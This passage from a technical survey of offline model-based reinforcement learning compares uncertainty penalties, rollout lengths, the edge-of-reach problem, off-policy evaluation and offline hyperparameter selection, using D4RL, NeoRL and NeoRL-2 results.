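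Lu and colleagues also asked whether the penalties detect model error or merely distance from the data. They scored each penalty by the probability that it ranks a bad step above an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 when the bad steps were the tenth with the largest model errors, and 0.79 when they were the tenth farthest from the batch. This penalty often permitted unfamiliar steps that the model predicted well. The researchers suggest that this freedom, which COMBO gives up, may explain some of the success of model-based methods.

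The planner weighs the penalty against reward, so the penalty must be the right size as well as rank errors correctly. Penalties that take a maximum over networks tend to grow with the ensemble, so a weight λ that suits five networks may be too large for ten. In Singh's audit of the ANYmal D model, the disagreement between networks had a similar scaling problem, which grew worse along the rollout.

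### Scores on D4RL

Most comparisons of these methods use D4RL and three simulated robots, the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Mixed" data contain everything recorded while a policy trained up to that level, and "medium-expert" data combine expert episodes with weaker ones. The table averages over the three robots, using scores that Yu and colleagues reported in 2020 for copying and for no penalty, and that Lu and colleagues collected in 2021 for the rest:

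| Data | Copying the actions | Model, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | MOPO with tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 64.9 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 99.1 | 102.4 |
| All | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 65.2 |

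Without a penalty, planning in a learned model did slightly worse overall than copying the recorded actions. It did much worse on medium-expert data, where copying can reproduce the expert, and better on random and mixed data, where fewer of the recorded actions were good. MOPO had a higher average but still did worse than copying on medium-expert data.

The last column uses essentially the same method as MOPO. Lu and colleagues used a search program to choose the type of penalty, λ, the number of networks and the rollout length separately for each dataset, and the average score rose from 36.7 to 65.2. On the hopper's medium-expert data, their own run of MOPO scored 24.9 with the usual settings and 105.8 with λ at 39.08 and rollouts of 43 steps. The original MOPO experiments tried only 1 and 5 for λ, and the same two values for rollout length. Much of the apparent advantage of MOReL and COMBO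 over MOPO may therefore come from tuning. The MOReL column also makes that method look better than it should, because its scores come from a later version of the datasets with better data.

The average was 49.0 with one setting for all 12 datasets and λ adjusted automatically. That is probably a fairer guide to what a user could expect, because tuning the settings for each dataset requires some way to score the resulting policies.

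The methods did worse on tasks with a simulated hand. Across six datasets in which the hand had to turn a pen or use a hammer, the tuned version averaged 20 and CQL averaged 46. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model failed to capture rewards that occur only when the task succeeds.

All of these scores are out of date. In 2022 Guo and colleagues reported beating the previous best results on 9 of 18 datasets, without tuning for each dataset. The older scores are still useful for seeing how a penalty or a change of settings affects a single method, but they don't measure what learned models can achieve today.

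### What pessimism costs

The first example also shows how pessimism can lose reward. Suppose the rarely tried action's true success rate is 90%. With four tries, its lower bound never exceeds 0.39, so the pessimistic learner always picks the action worth 0.7 and loses 0.2 in expected reward on each choice. Certainty equivalence picks the better action whenever it succeeded at least three times in the batch, which happens in 95% of batches. If the true rate is only 50%, certainty equivalence picks the worse action in 31% of batches, and the pessimistic learner never does.

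Which of these cases is more likely depends on who collected the data. Li and colleagues point out that when the behaviour policy resembles the best one, poorly covered actions are mostly bad, so ignoring them does little harm. For example, an experienced physician probably had reasons for rarely prescribing a treatment. The argument is weaker if the treatment is new, or if the records come from a poor policy that is due to be replaced. Worst-case theorems favour pessimism because they address the bad case, regardless of how often the good one occurs.

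The right degree of pessimism also varies widely and is hard to predict. Lu and colleagues found that the best values of λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08, although some of that range reflects the different scales of the penalties. In the ANYmal D experiment, values below and above the right one gave useless policies, and the simulated reward did not help identify the right value.

An ensemble can also agree and be wrong. Its networks usually share a design and a dataset, so they may extrapolate in the same way. Recall the system s′ = 0.9s + a, whose behaviour policy always set a = −0.5s, so that every record satisfies s′ = 0.4s. Suppose the learner fits five linear models by least squares with a slight preference for small coefficients, as many training methods have. All five arrive at almost exactly

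s′ = 0.32s − 0.16a

This fits every record but gets even the direction of the action's effect wrong. For a = 0, it predicts that the state shrinks by 68% in one step, when the true figure is 10%. The five models make the same predictions everywhere, so MOReL's disagreement is zero, and their predicted standard deviations are close to zero because they fit the batch so closely. Neither penalty therefore stops the planner from using actions whose effects the model has never learned.

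Methods that use the batch directly do better here. In a tabular version of the problem, the batch would contain no records of a = 0 in any state but zero, so VI-LCB would give that action the largest possible confidence width in those states. COMBO would lower the action's value as soon as it appeared in rollouts. Neither method checks whether the records are correct, so a state-action pair with many altered records would look well covered.

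## Choosing how far ahead to plan in the model

A penalty steers the planner away from places where the model may be wrong. The learner can also rely on the model for fewer steps. It can plan with a lower discount factor than the task's, so that distant rewards count for less, or it can stop its rollouts early and use a learned value function to estimate the rest of the return. Both methods reduce the model error that accumulates, but a lower discount factor gives less weight to rewards that may matter, and shorter rollouts depend on a value function that may be wrong.

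### What a rollout leaves to the critic

An actor-critic that simulates k steps can train its critic towards

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ(sₖ, aₖ)

The model supplies the rewards and states. The critic supplies the last term, its current estimate of all rewards after step k. This is bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to train another.

Lengthening the rollout shifts the value estimate from depending mostly on the critic to depending mostly on the model. With γ = 0.99, the critic's term has a weight of 0.99 after one step, 0.90 after ten and 0.37 after a hundred. The critic's errors also feed back into its own targets. If every update adds a bias b, the total bias settles at b/(1−γᵏ) for k-step rollouts, which is 100b for one step, 10.5b for ten and 1.6b for a hundred. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) regard this build-up as one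 of the main obstacles to offline learning on long tasks.

Changing the rollout length k changes how much of the return estimate comes from the model and how much from the critic, but the objective stays the same. Lowering the discount factor γ changes the objective itself, so it is surprising that this can help.

### Planning with a lower discount factor

Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 1 and another gives none. Each action then leads with probability ½ to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to a state that never gives a reward. The first action is better by 1. The learner is given the rewards but has to estimate the probabilities from four records of each action.

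At the task's discount factor of 0.99, the good state is worth 100. One extra lucky record for the second action therefore raises that action's estimated value by about 25, far more than the certain reward of 1, and the learner picks the wrong action in 36% of batches. If the learner plans with a discount factor of 0.4, the good state is worth only 1.67, or 0.67 after discounting. That is less than the certain reward, so no batch can make the second action look better.

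The same discount factor of 0.4 would lead to a much worse choice if the second action always led to the good state and the first never did. The second action would be worth 99 and the first 1, but the learner would still choose the first for its immediate reward.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the benefit of a low discount factor as protection against overfitting. They fix the rewards and count the policies that are optimal under at least one transition function. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy is the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. The set never shrinks as γ rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless every state offers the highest reward. A low discount factor therefore leaves fewer policies that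 the planner could choose because of errors in the batch.

They also bound the reward lost. Let γ₀ be the task's discount factor, γ the one used for planning, and m the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. With S states, A actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, and n samples of every state-action pair, the loss is at most

1/(1−γ₀) − 1/(1−γ) + 2/(1−γ)² × √(ln(2SAm/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1−δ. The difference between the two horizons is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it falls as γ rises. The term with the square root is the cost of the estimated model, and it grows with γ.

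For 10 states, 2 actions, γ₀ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is easy to minimise if m is set to its maximum of 1,024. The planning horizon that minimises it grows as the square root of n and reaches ten steps at about 11,000 samples per state-action pair. The bound on the loss is still 95 at that point, and no policy can lose more than 100. The bound therefore explains why the best horizon grows with the data, but it is far too loose to use for choosing a horizon.

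The benefit in experiments is much larger than the bound suggests. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size, with a task discount of 0.99, and sampled batches of 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the result on environments from the same distribution. In *POMRL* (2022), giving more weight to a correct prior belief about the transitions also lengthened the best horizon.

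Random environments favour short horizons, because each action leads to a random mixture of states and its effects soon fade. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a case where a short horizon fails, using a chain slightly longer than the learner's horizon. A greedy policy that collects the immediate rewards is optimal for the truncated return but not for the task, so more data would not help. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* analyses how the loss from shallow planning depends on the structure of the rewards and transitions, even with an accurate model.

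A learner can choose the discount factor by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues divided the records into three parts, planned in a model fitted to two of them, and evaluated the policy at the task's own discount factor in a model fitted to the third. On random environments this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every dataset size. When the third part is small, the evaluation is biased because its values are computed from estimated probabilities.

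### Short rollouts from recorded states

Methods that use neural networks more often shorten the rollouts and keep the task's discount factor. The usual scheme comes from MBPO, an online learning method that Michael Janner and co-workers published in 2019. Each rollout starts from a state at any point in a recorded episode and lasts k steps. The actor and critic train on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps.

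Branching rollouts from recorded states lets the learner practise late parts of a task without simulating the early parts. If each simulated step has a 1% chance of an error, a rollout from the start of the task has a 0.7% chance of reaching step 500 without one. A five-step rollout from a recorded state at step 495 has a 95% chance.

Offline methods such as MOPO adopted this scheme, often with rollouts of k = 1 or 5 steps. Their guarantees, however, assume that the planner solves the whole penalised problem in the model. With five-step rollouts and γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout still has a weight of γ⁵ ≈ 0.95 in the value target, so the critic must be accurate at states the simulation reaches only on its final step.

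### The edge-of-reach problem

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a critic trained on k-step rollouts can fail even if the model is perfect. They call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner.

Consider a corridor of numbered rooms. Staying in room 0 pays 1 at every step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, and nothing else pays. The batch contains only room 0, the model is exact, and rollouts last two steps. The critic can then go wrong as follows:

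1. A rollout that moves right twice produces two simulated records, one from room 0 to room 1 and one from room 1 to room 2.
2. The critic updates its values for rooms 0 and 1, where these records begin. Room 2 appears only as a next state, so no record updates its value.
3. The target for moving right from room 1 is 0.9 times the highest value in room 2. That value is whatever the untrained critic happens to output, say 20.
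4. Moving right is therefore worth 18 from room 1 and 16.2 from room 0. Staying for one step and then moving is worth 15.6, so the actor moves right.
5. Later rollouts also stop in room 2, and the learner never finds out that nothing there pays.

The learned policy earns 0 instead of 10. If the values were stored in a table, the false value would stay at 20. In a neural network, raising the values of rooms 0 and 1 tends to raise the value of room 2 too, which raises the targets again, so the estimates can grow without limit. A three-step rollout would correct the value of room 2 but move the edge to room 3.

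This is closely related to a failure that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup found in model-free methods, where the critic has to value actions missing from the dataset. The model lets the learner try those actions, but when a rollout stops in an unfamiliar state, the learner cannot try any action there. Sims and colleagues prove that an error e at the last state, step k, adds γᵏ⁻ᵗe to the value at an earlier step t. At γ = 0.99, more than 95% of the error at the end of a five-step rollout reaches even the second state.

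### Replacing the model with the truth

Sims and colleagues tested whether model error is the only problem by replacing the learned model on D4RL with the physics simulator that defines the task, while keeping the short rollouts. With exact dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and similar methods are all zero and the methods become identical. The table compares the scores of this single method under exact dynamics with the learned-model scores of MOBILE, a strong penalty-based method from 2023. The RAVL columns show the scores of the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

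| Data | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty-based methods, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
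| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Using the exact model reduced the penalty-based procedure's average score from 96.7 to 38.5. Most of the drop came from the hopper and walker, while the half-cheetah scores barely fell on two of its three datasets.

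In a toy task that isolates the cause, a point moves on a plane and each action is added to its position. Rollouts started in a central square and lasted 10 steps, although the task lasts 30, and the learner again used the exact dynamics. Performance improved for about 25 passes of training. The policy then began to drift towards places where the critic had no data, and after about 160 passes it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved towards an arbitrary point on the edge regardless of the reward.

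Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This affected only 0.4% of the states sampled, but it restored learning completely. Because they changed nothing else, the test is strong evidence that these states caused the failure in this task.

### Taking the lowest of several critics

Nobody can supply correct values in a real problem, so RAVL, short for reach-aware value learning, uses disagreement between critics to find the states that need correcting. It trains N critics from different random starting weights and gives them all the target

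r + γ × the lowest Q(s′, a′) among the N critics

In states where the critics have been trained, their values are similar, so taking the minimum changes little. In states at the edge, where they have not been trained, each critic's value still depends on its random initial weights, so the values vary widely and the lowest is well below the average. If the values are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. An extra term in the loss keeps the critics from becoming too similar. RAVL used ten critics on every D4RL dataset except one, which needed thirty.

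This is still pessimism, but about values instead of the model's predictions, so it doesn't disappear when the model improves. With exact dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table. With learned models and no penalty for model uncertainty, it averaged 77.3 on the full set of twelve, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE.

A learner can also avoid bootstrapping from an untrained state. MOReL's HALT state has a fixed low value, which gives the critic a known target whenever the threshold ends a rollout. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) stops a rollout when the policy strays too far from the data and makes no value update from the cut-off step. This keeps an unfounded value from affecting other estimates, but the critic learns nothing about the action that crossed the limit.

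Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, train the critic without any simulated steps. Before each action, their learner searches a short tree of possible futures and averages two estimates of an action's value, one directly from the critic and one from the simulated future. Each extra level of search adds model error to the simulated estimate but doesn't make the critic's estimate worse. They designed the method for learners that keep collecting data. On a fixed batch, the critic would again have to value actions that nobody had tried.

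### How much of the failure on D4RL this explains

Sims and colleagues argue that edge-of-reach states are the main source of trouble on D4RL, more than model errors, and that penalties work there largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. But the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's critics was only 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so the penalty identifies these states roughly at best.

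The size of the critic's errors supports their argument. Without a penalty, estimated values on one walker dataset rose above 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a policy would have to earn about 10⁸ per step to justify such a value. The simulated rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true ones, so inflated rewards in the model cannot have caused the increase.

The exact-dynamics experiment shows that short rollouts can ruin learning without any model error, but not that error in a learned model is harmless. RAVL's scores with learned models are better evidence on that point, because they show that a learner can do nearly as well on D4RL without penalising model uncertainty. The MOPO experiments provide similar evidence, since using the true error as the penalty instead of an estimate brought little improvement.

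This may not extend far beyond D4RL. Sims and colleagues note that models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, and that other problems could involve both kinds of error. Rollouts of one to five steps also give a policy little opportunity to exploit the model, whereas the ANYmal D policies that exploited their model were trained on rollouts of 100 steps. In their tests on camera images, Sims and colleagues still kept a penalty for disagreement between models because it improved RAVL's results.

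### Long rollouts without a penalty

If short rollouts rely too heavily on the critic, longer ones might remove the need for pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests this with NEUBAY, which trains a policy to do well on average over an ensemble of 100 models that approximates a Bayesian posterior. Each rollout uses one model throughout, and the policy has a memory of earlier steps, so it can learn to recognise which kind of environment it is in and adapt.

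Suppose a learner will have 100 plays on two slot machines, and all its records come from one that pays half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always plays the familiar machine and wins 50 times on average. A learner that averages over the possibilities may try the other machine first. If that machine pays 10% of the time, ten trial plays lose 4 wins on average compared with the familiar machine. If it pays 90% of the time, staying with it for all 100 plays gains 40. Averaging over the possibilities is attractive where the first few mistakes do little harm and their results are visible, which is not true of many medical decisions.

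NEUBAY's rollouts start from recorded states and the history that led to them, and typically last 64 to 512 steps. At γ = 0.99, the critic's term has a weight of 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512. To keep the predictions from diverging, the network normalises its internal features before predicting the change in state, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. A rollout stops when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the largest value in the batch, so the learner still avoids simulating where the models disagree most.

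Lowering this limit shortens the rollouts. The researchers tested the effect on D4RL's running robots and on NeoRL, a benchmark with the same robots and narrower data:

| Disagreement at which a rollout stops | D4RL average | NeoRL average |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value in the batch | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

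The lower limits kept the simulation where the models agreed more closely, but performance collapsed, and value estimates were far above the policies' actual returns. The edge-of-reach account predicts this for a learner with short rollouts and no pessimism.

Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY made little difference to its average D4RL score, while a large one reduced the average to 57.4. Some individual effects were large, however. On the hopper's medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Using a smaller ensemble also lowered the average, to 65.9 with five models.

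NEUBAY roughly matched the best pessimistic method on D4RL's running tasks, scoring 80.1 against 83.6, but fell further behind on NeoRL, scoring 64.7 against 73.3. It had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. Its results depended heavily on the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

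### Predicting several steps at once

A multistep model predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, so it needs fewer predictions to simulate a long rollout. Park and colleagues' method, MAC, covers ten steps with each prediction, so it simulates 100 steps in ten predictions. On a recorded 100-step trajectory from a puzzle task, the error of a one-step model kept growing, while models that predicted longer sequences were much more accurate.

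MAC restricts the planner without an uncertainty penalty. A separate network learns to imitate the action sequences in the batch. The policy draws several sequences from this network and takes the one with the highest estimated value, so the model rarely has to predict the result of an unfamiliar sequence. Replacing this method with a policy trained directly towards higher values reduced the success rate from 50% to 2% in moving two cubes, and from 100% to 40% in a task with several objects.

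They also trained MAC on simulated robot tasks with up to 100 million recorded steps. The hardest tasks take 700 to 3,000 steps to complete. Success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Best other model-based method | Best model-free method | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving eight cubes | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Large button puzzle | 1 | 91 | 99 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0 | 82 | 0 |

One-step predictions never solved the eight-cube task. Sequences of 25 actions performed worse than shorter ones because the model has more to learn and the policy has to choose all 25 actions without observing the states in between.

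Park and colleagues attribute the failure in the maze to contact with the ground, which changes the motion so abruptly that model errors build up even with ten-step predictions. NEUBAY also did poorly on tasks with a four-legged robot navigating a maze, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based method. Neither longer rollouts nor multistep predictions have yet made up for a poor model in such tasks.

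### Matching the length to the problem

A low planning discount factor works well when the dataset is small and the effects of an action soon fade. It works poorly in a maze with a reward only at the exit, because the discounted reward may be too small to make the learner move. Short rollouts work well when the model's predictions deteriorate within a few steps, provided that the critic gives conservative value estimates for states it has never trained on or the rollout ends in a state whose value is known.

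Long rollouts need a model that stays accurate under the new policy and a reliable signal for when it no longer is. NEUBAY's results suggest that both are possible with moderately varied data but often not with narrow data. For long recorded trajectories of smooth manipulation, there is better evidence for predicting several steps at once than for applying a one-step model repeatedly.

The best planning length may vary across the environment. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how much model error accumulates from each state and sets the planning horizon to match, while NEUBAY's stopping rule adjusts the length during each rollout. Such rules still leave other settings to choose. NEUBAY's developers ran the finished policies in the real task to tune two of these settings for each dataset: the learning rate of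 the policy's memory and the share of recorded data in training.

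## Checking a policy before it is run

NEUBAY's developers could run their finished policies in the real task and keep the settings that worked. A hospital or a chemical plant usually can't, so it has to judge a new policy from its recorded data alone. The easiest figure to get is the return the policy earned in the model. But this tends to be an overestimate, because the planner chose the policy for its high return in the model. Even the ANYmal D policies that fell over had high returns there. Other checks make better use of the data, but they also become unreliable where there is little of it.

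### Accurate models and bad policies

One can test a model on records held back from training, but a low error on those records doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training minimises the average prediction error and the user wants high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and showed how large it can be.

In one experiment, planning with a neural network trained to model a cart balancing a pole earned a reward of 176. A search program then altered the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without making the held-out transitions less likely under the model. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The original and altered models led to similar plans except around one time step, where a small change in the model greatly affected the outcome.

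This search shows that such models exist, but not how common they are. Lambert and colleagues therefore also compared likelihood with reward across 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. When they measured likelihood on an expert's records, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. When the records covered the whole range of states and actions, they found no clear relation. For the cart, reward also peaked during training and then fell while the held-out likelihood was still improving, so stopping at the lowest held-out error would have been too late.

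Their remedy was to give more weight to transitions close to the best trajectory. It helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys later solutions, and the value-aware losses described earlier address the same problem. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable when a learner has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes. This argument assumes that the model is fitted to data from the current policy. An offline learner's policy moves away from its data even when the environment stays the same, so the argument gives little reason to accept the mismatch in offline learning.

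In *NeoRL*, a set of offline tasks designed to resemble industrial use, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) chose the model with the lowest held-out error and trained policies in it with no penalty. On one half-cheetah dataset, the policy that collected the data earned 9,020 when run without the noise added during collection, but the new policy earned −89. A version of the new policy that had to stay close to the recorded behaviour earned 9,123. Qin and colleagues blame model exploitation, but the rollouts lasted only ten steps, so part of the error may also have come from the value function.

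### Reweighting the recorded returns

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another produced. Importance weighting does this without a model. It multiplies the return of each recorded trajectory by

weight = product over steps of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π is the policy under test and π_b the behaviour policy, and averages the results. Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one count for more. The estimate is unbiased if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and it sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take.

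Importance-sampling estimates can have high variance. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the behaviour policy takes that action one time in ten. A five-step trajectory then matches the new policy throughout with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A matching trajectory has a weight of 100,000, and all others have a weight of 0.

Suppose also that every matching trajectory has a return of 1, so that the policy's true value is 1. In a batch of 100,000 trajectories, the estimate equals the number of matches:

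| Matching trajectories | Probability | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 2 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3 or more |

The standard deviation of the estimate is 1, as large as the value itself. Reducing it to 0.1 would take ten million trajectories. With ten steps instead of five, only one trajectory in ten billion would match.

Estimation errors do more harm when the user compares many policies. If 100 candidates were all worth 1 and their estimates were independent, at least one would almost certainly be estimated at 3 or more, and the user would pick one of those.

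Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. In this example, it gives exactly 1 whenever there is a match and no estimate otherwise. If one trajectory carries nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that trajectory's return, even if the new policy's average return is very different.

Neither version helps if the behaviour policy always took the same action in a given state, as many industrial controllers do. The dataset then has no records of the different actions a new policy would take in that state.

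### Fitting the policy's values, or a second model

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of weights. It repeatedly fits Q(s, a) to

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

over the whole batch, where π(s′) is the action that the policy under test would take in the next state. There is no maximum over actions, because the aim is to value a given policy and not to find a better one. The policy's estimated value is its average Q-value in the starting states.

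This method needs records of individual actions rather than whole trajectories, but it still fails when those records are missing. Suppose the dataset in the two-state example has no record of staying in B, and the policy being evaluated moves from A to B and then stays there. Its true value from A is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The target for moving from A is 0 + 0.9 × Q(B, stay), but the dataset has no record for updating Q(B, stay). If the network happens to output 20 for it, the policy's estimated value from A is 18.

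The remaining method is to fit a second model to records that the planner never used, run the finished policy in it and average the returns. Mannor and colleagues suggested splitting the data this way. If the first model predicted short trips on ice because of a few lucky records, a model fitted to other trips would probably expose the mistake. This method can also handle longer tasks than importance weighting, because it doesn't need matching trajectories.

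But both models can be unreliable for the same combinations of state and action, as they would be with records from the controller that always set a = −0.5s. Holding records back also leaves fewer for learning the policy.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, try to bound the loss itself using only offline data. Their method is for several agents that share a task but each see only part of it. If I is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true environment and the learned models on the batch, and C bounds how far the policies' visits differ from the batch, the reward lost is at most

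2R √(1 − exp(−C·I / (1−γ)))

where R sets the scale of the returns. With γ = 0.99, C = 2 and I = 0.001, the bound is 0.85R. The learner doesn't know C, and it can't compute I either, because that requires knowing how random the true environment is. It can observe only how I changes as the model improves.

In practice, Xiong and colleagues estimate the loss from the return that their model predicts. On the walker, the estimated and true losses followed the same trend as the dataset grew, and both levelled off at about 500,000 records. But a policy that exploits errors in the model would have a high predicted return and therefore a low estimated loss, so the estimate can miss the failure that is most important to detect.

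### Choosing settings without the environment

Offline learners have many hyperparameters to set before training, such as the penalty weight λ and the rollout length. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the transition model's hyperparameters are easier to choose because held-out transitions can guide the choice, while there is no equivalent test set for a policy. The paper's solution is to let the user adjust one hyperparameter while the policy runs.

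Off-policy evaluation could be used to check a policy before it is run, but it has hyperparameters of its own. Zhang and Jiang (2021) call this a chicken-and-egg situation in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They developed a policy selection method that has no hyperparameters and worked on Atari games. In tasks with continuous actions, poor critics (learned value functions) made the method less effective, so they combined it with off-policy evaluation.

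Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) found in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods are sensitive to their settings. But by carefully choosing the learning algorithm and the method for estimating Q-values, they could rank the resulting policies reliably. The policies they selected were close to the best available, even in tasks with camera images and long horizons.

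Most researchers avoid the problem by running the policies. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers on offline learning report results for the best settings. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) says that model-based methods most commonly select settings by online evaluation. It also tests an offline rule, which picks the settings with the lowest sum of the average Q-value and its variance over the last 100 training iterations. This rule gave worse policies than online tuning.

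Suppose 20 hyperparameter settings produce policies whose true scores are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 20 scores about 69 on average. A researcher who can run all the policies can find the best one and accurately report its score, but a user who has to choose one without being able to tell them apart can expect a score of only 50.

### NeoRL and its successor

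*NeoRL* was designed to test the whole process, including the choice of policy. The 2022 version, by Qin, Zhang and colleagues, contains 52 tasks from areas such as robot locomotion, industrial control, share trading and sales promotion. The data come from policies that perform at about 25%, 50% or 75% of expert level and explore little. A separate policy of similar quality supplies a smaller test set, so users can select a policy using data that were not used for training.

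Qin and colleagues chose each method's settings in three ways: by running the policies, by fitted Q-evaluation and by weighted importance sampling. They then ranked the methods and several baselines by their true performance. The working policy is the one already in use, without the noise added during data collection. BREMEN, like MOPO, is model-based. Lower average ranks are better, and 1 is the best possible:

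| How the settings were chosen | Working policy | Copying the actions | CQL | BREMEN | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the policies | 4.88 | 5.04 | 2.19 | 5.31 | 7.69 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.35 | 6.25 | 8.13 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 3.69 | 3.77 | 4.60 | 6.25 | 7.88 |

CQL was clearly the best method with online selection, but with offline selection it fell behind both the working policy and simple copying. The working policy performed the same in all three rows, and its rank improved only because the learned policies got worse.

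The 2021 version of NeoRL examines fitted Q-evaluation more closely on nine walker datasets. The candidates were policies that all the methods saved during the second half of training, and scores ran from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A policy picked at random scored 0.430 on average, and the one with the highest estimated value scored 0.091. The correlation between estimated and true ranks was −0.005. The best of the five policies with the highest estimates averaged 0.334, which is also below the average for a random pick.

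An uninformative estimate would have done as well as random choice, so the worse result suggests that the method gave its highest estimates to bad policies whose values it greatly overestimated, as the optimiser's curse would predict. The results may differ from those of Paine and colleagues because of the candidate policies. Qin and colleagues pooled policies from very different algorithms and trained on narrow data, while Paine and colleagues controlled the algorithm and the value estimates. Offline ranking may therefore work for variants of one well-behaved method but fail for an arbitrary collection of policies.

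*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the successor to NeoRL, presents seven simulated tasks based on difficulties its developers met in industrial work. These include delayed effects, outside disturbances, safety limits and small datasets. Each dataset comes from policies that always take the same action in a given state. The table gives average scores, scaled so that an expert scores 100. TD3+BC is a model-free method that penalizes departures from the recorded actions.

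| Task | Recorded data | Copying | TD3+BC | MOPO | COMBO | RAMBO | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | 82.0 | −26.3 | 55.5 | 24.1 | 65.5 |
| Blood glucose | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 34.6 | 23.2 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 72.8 | 79.7 | −27.7 | 74.7 | −44.2 | 43.7 |
| Hopper, varying friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 35.1 |
| Masses on springs | 56.6 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 64.4 |
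| Nuclear fusion | 48.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 | −11.6 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 5.0 |
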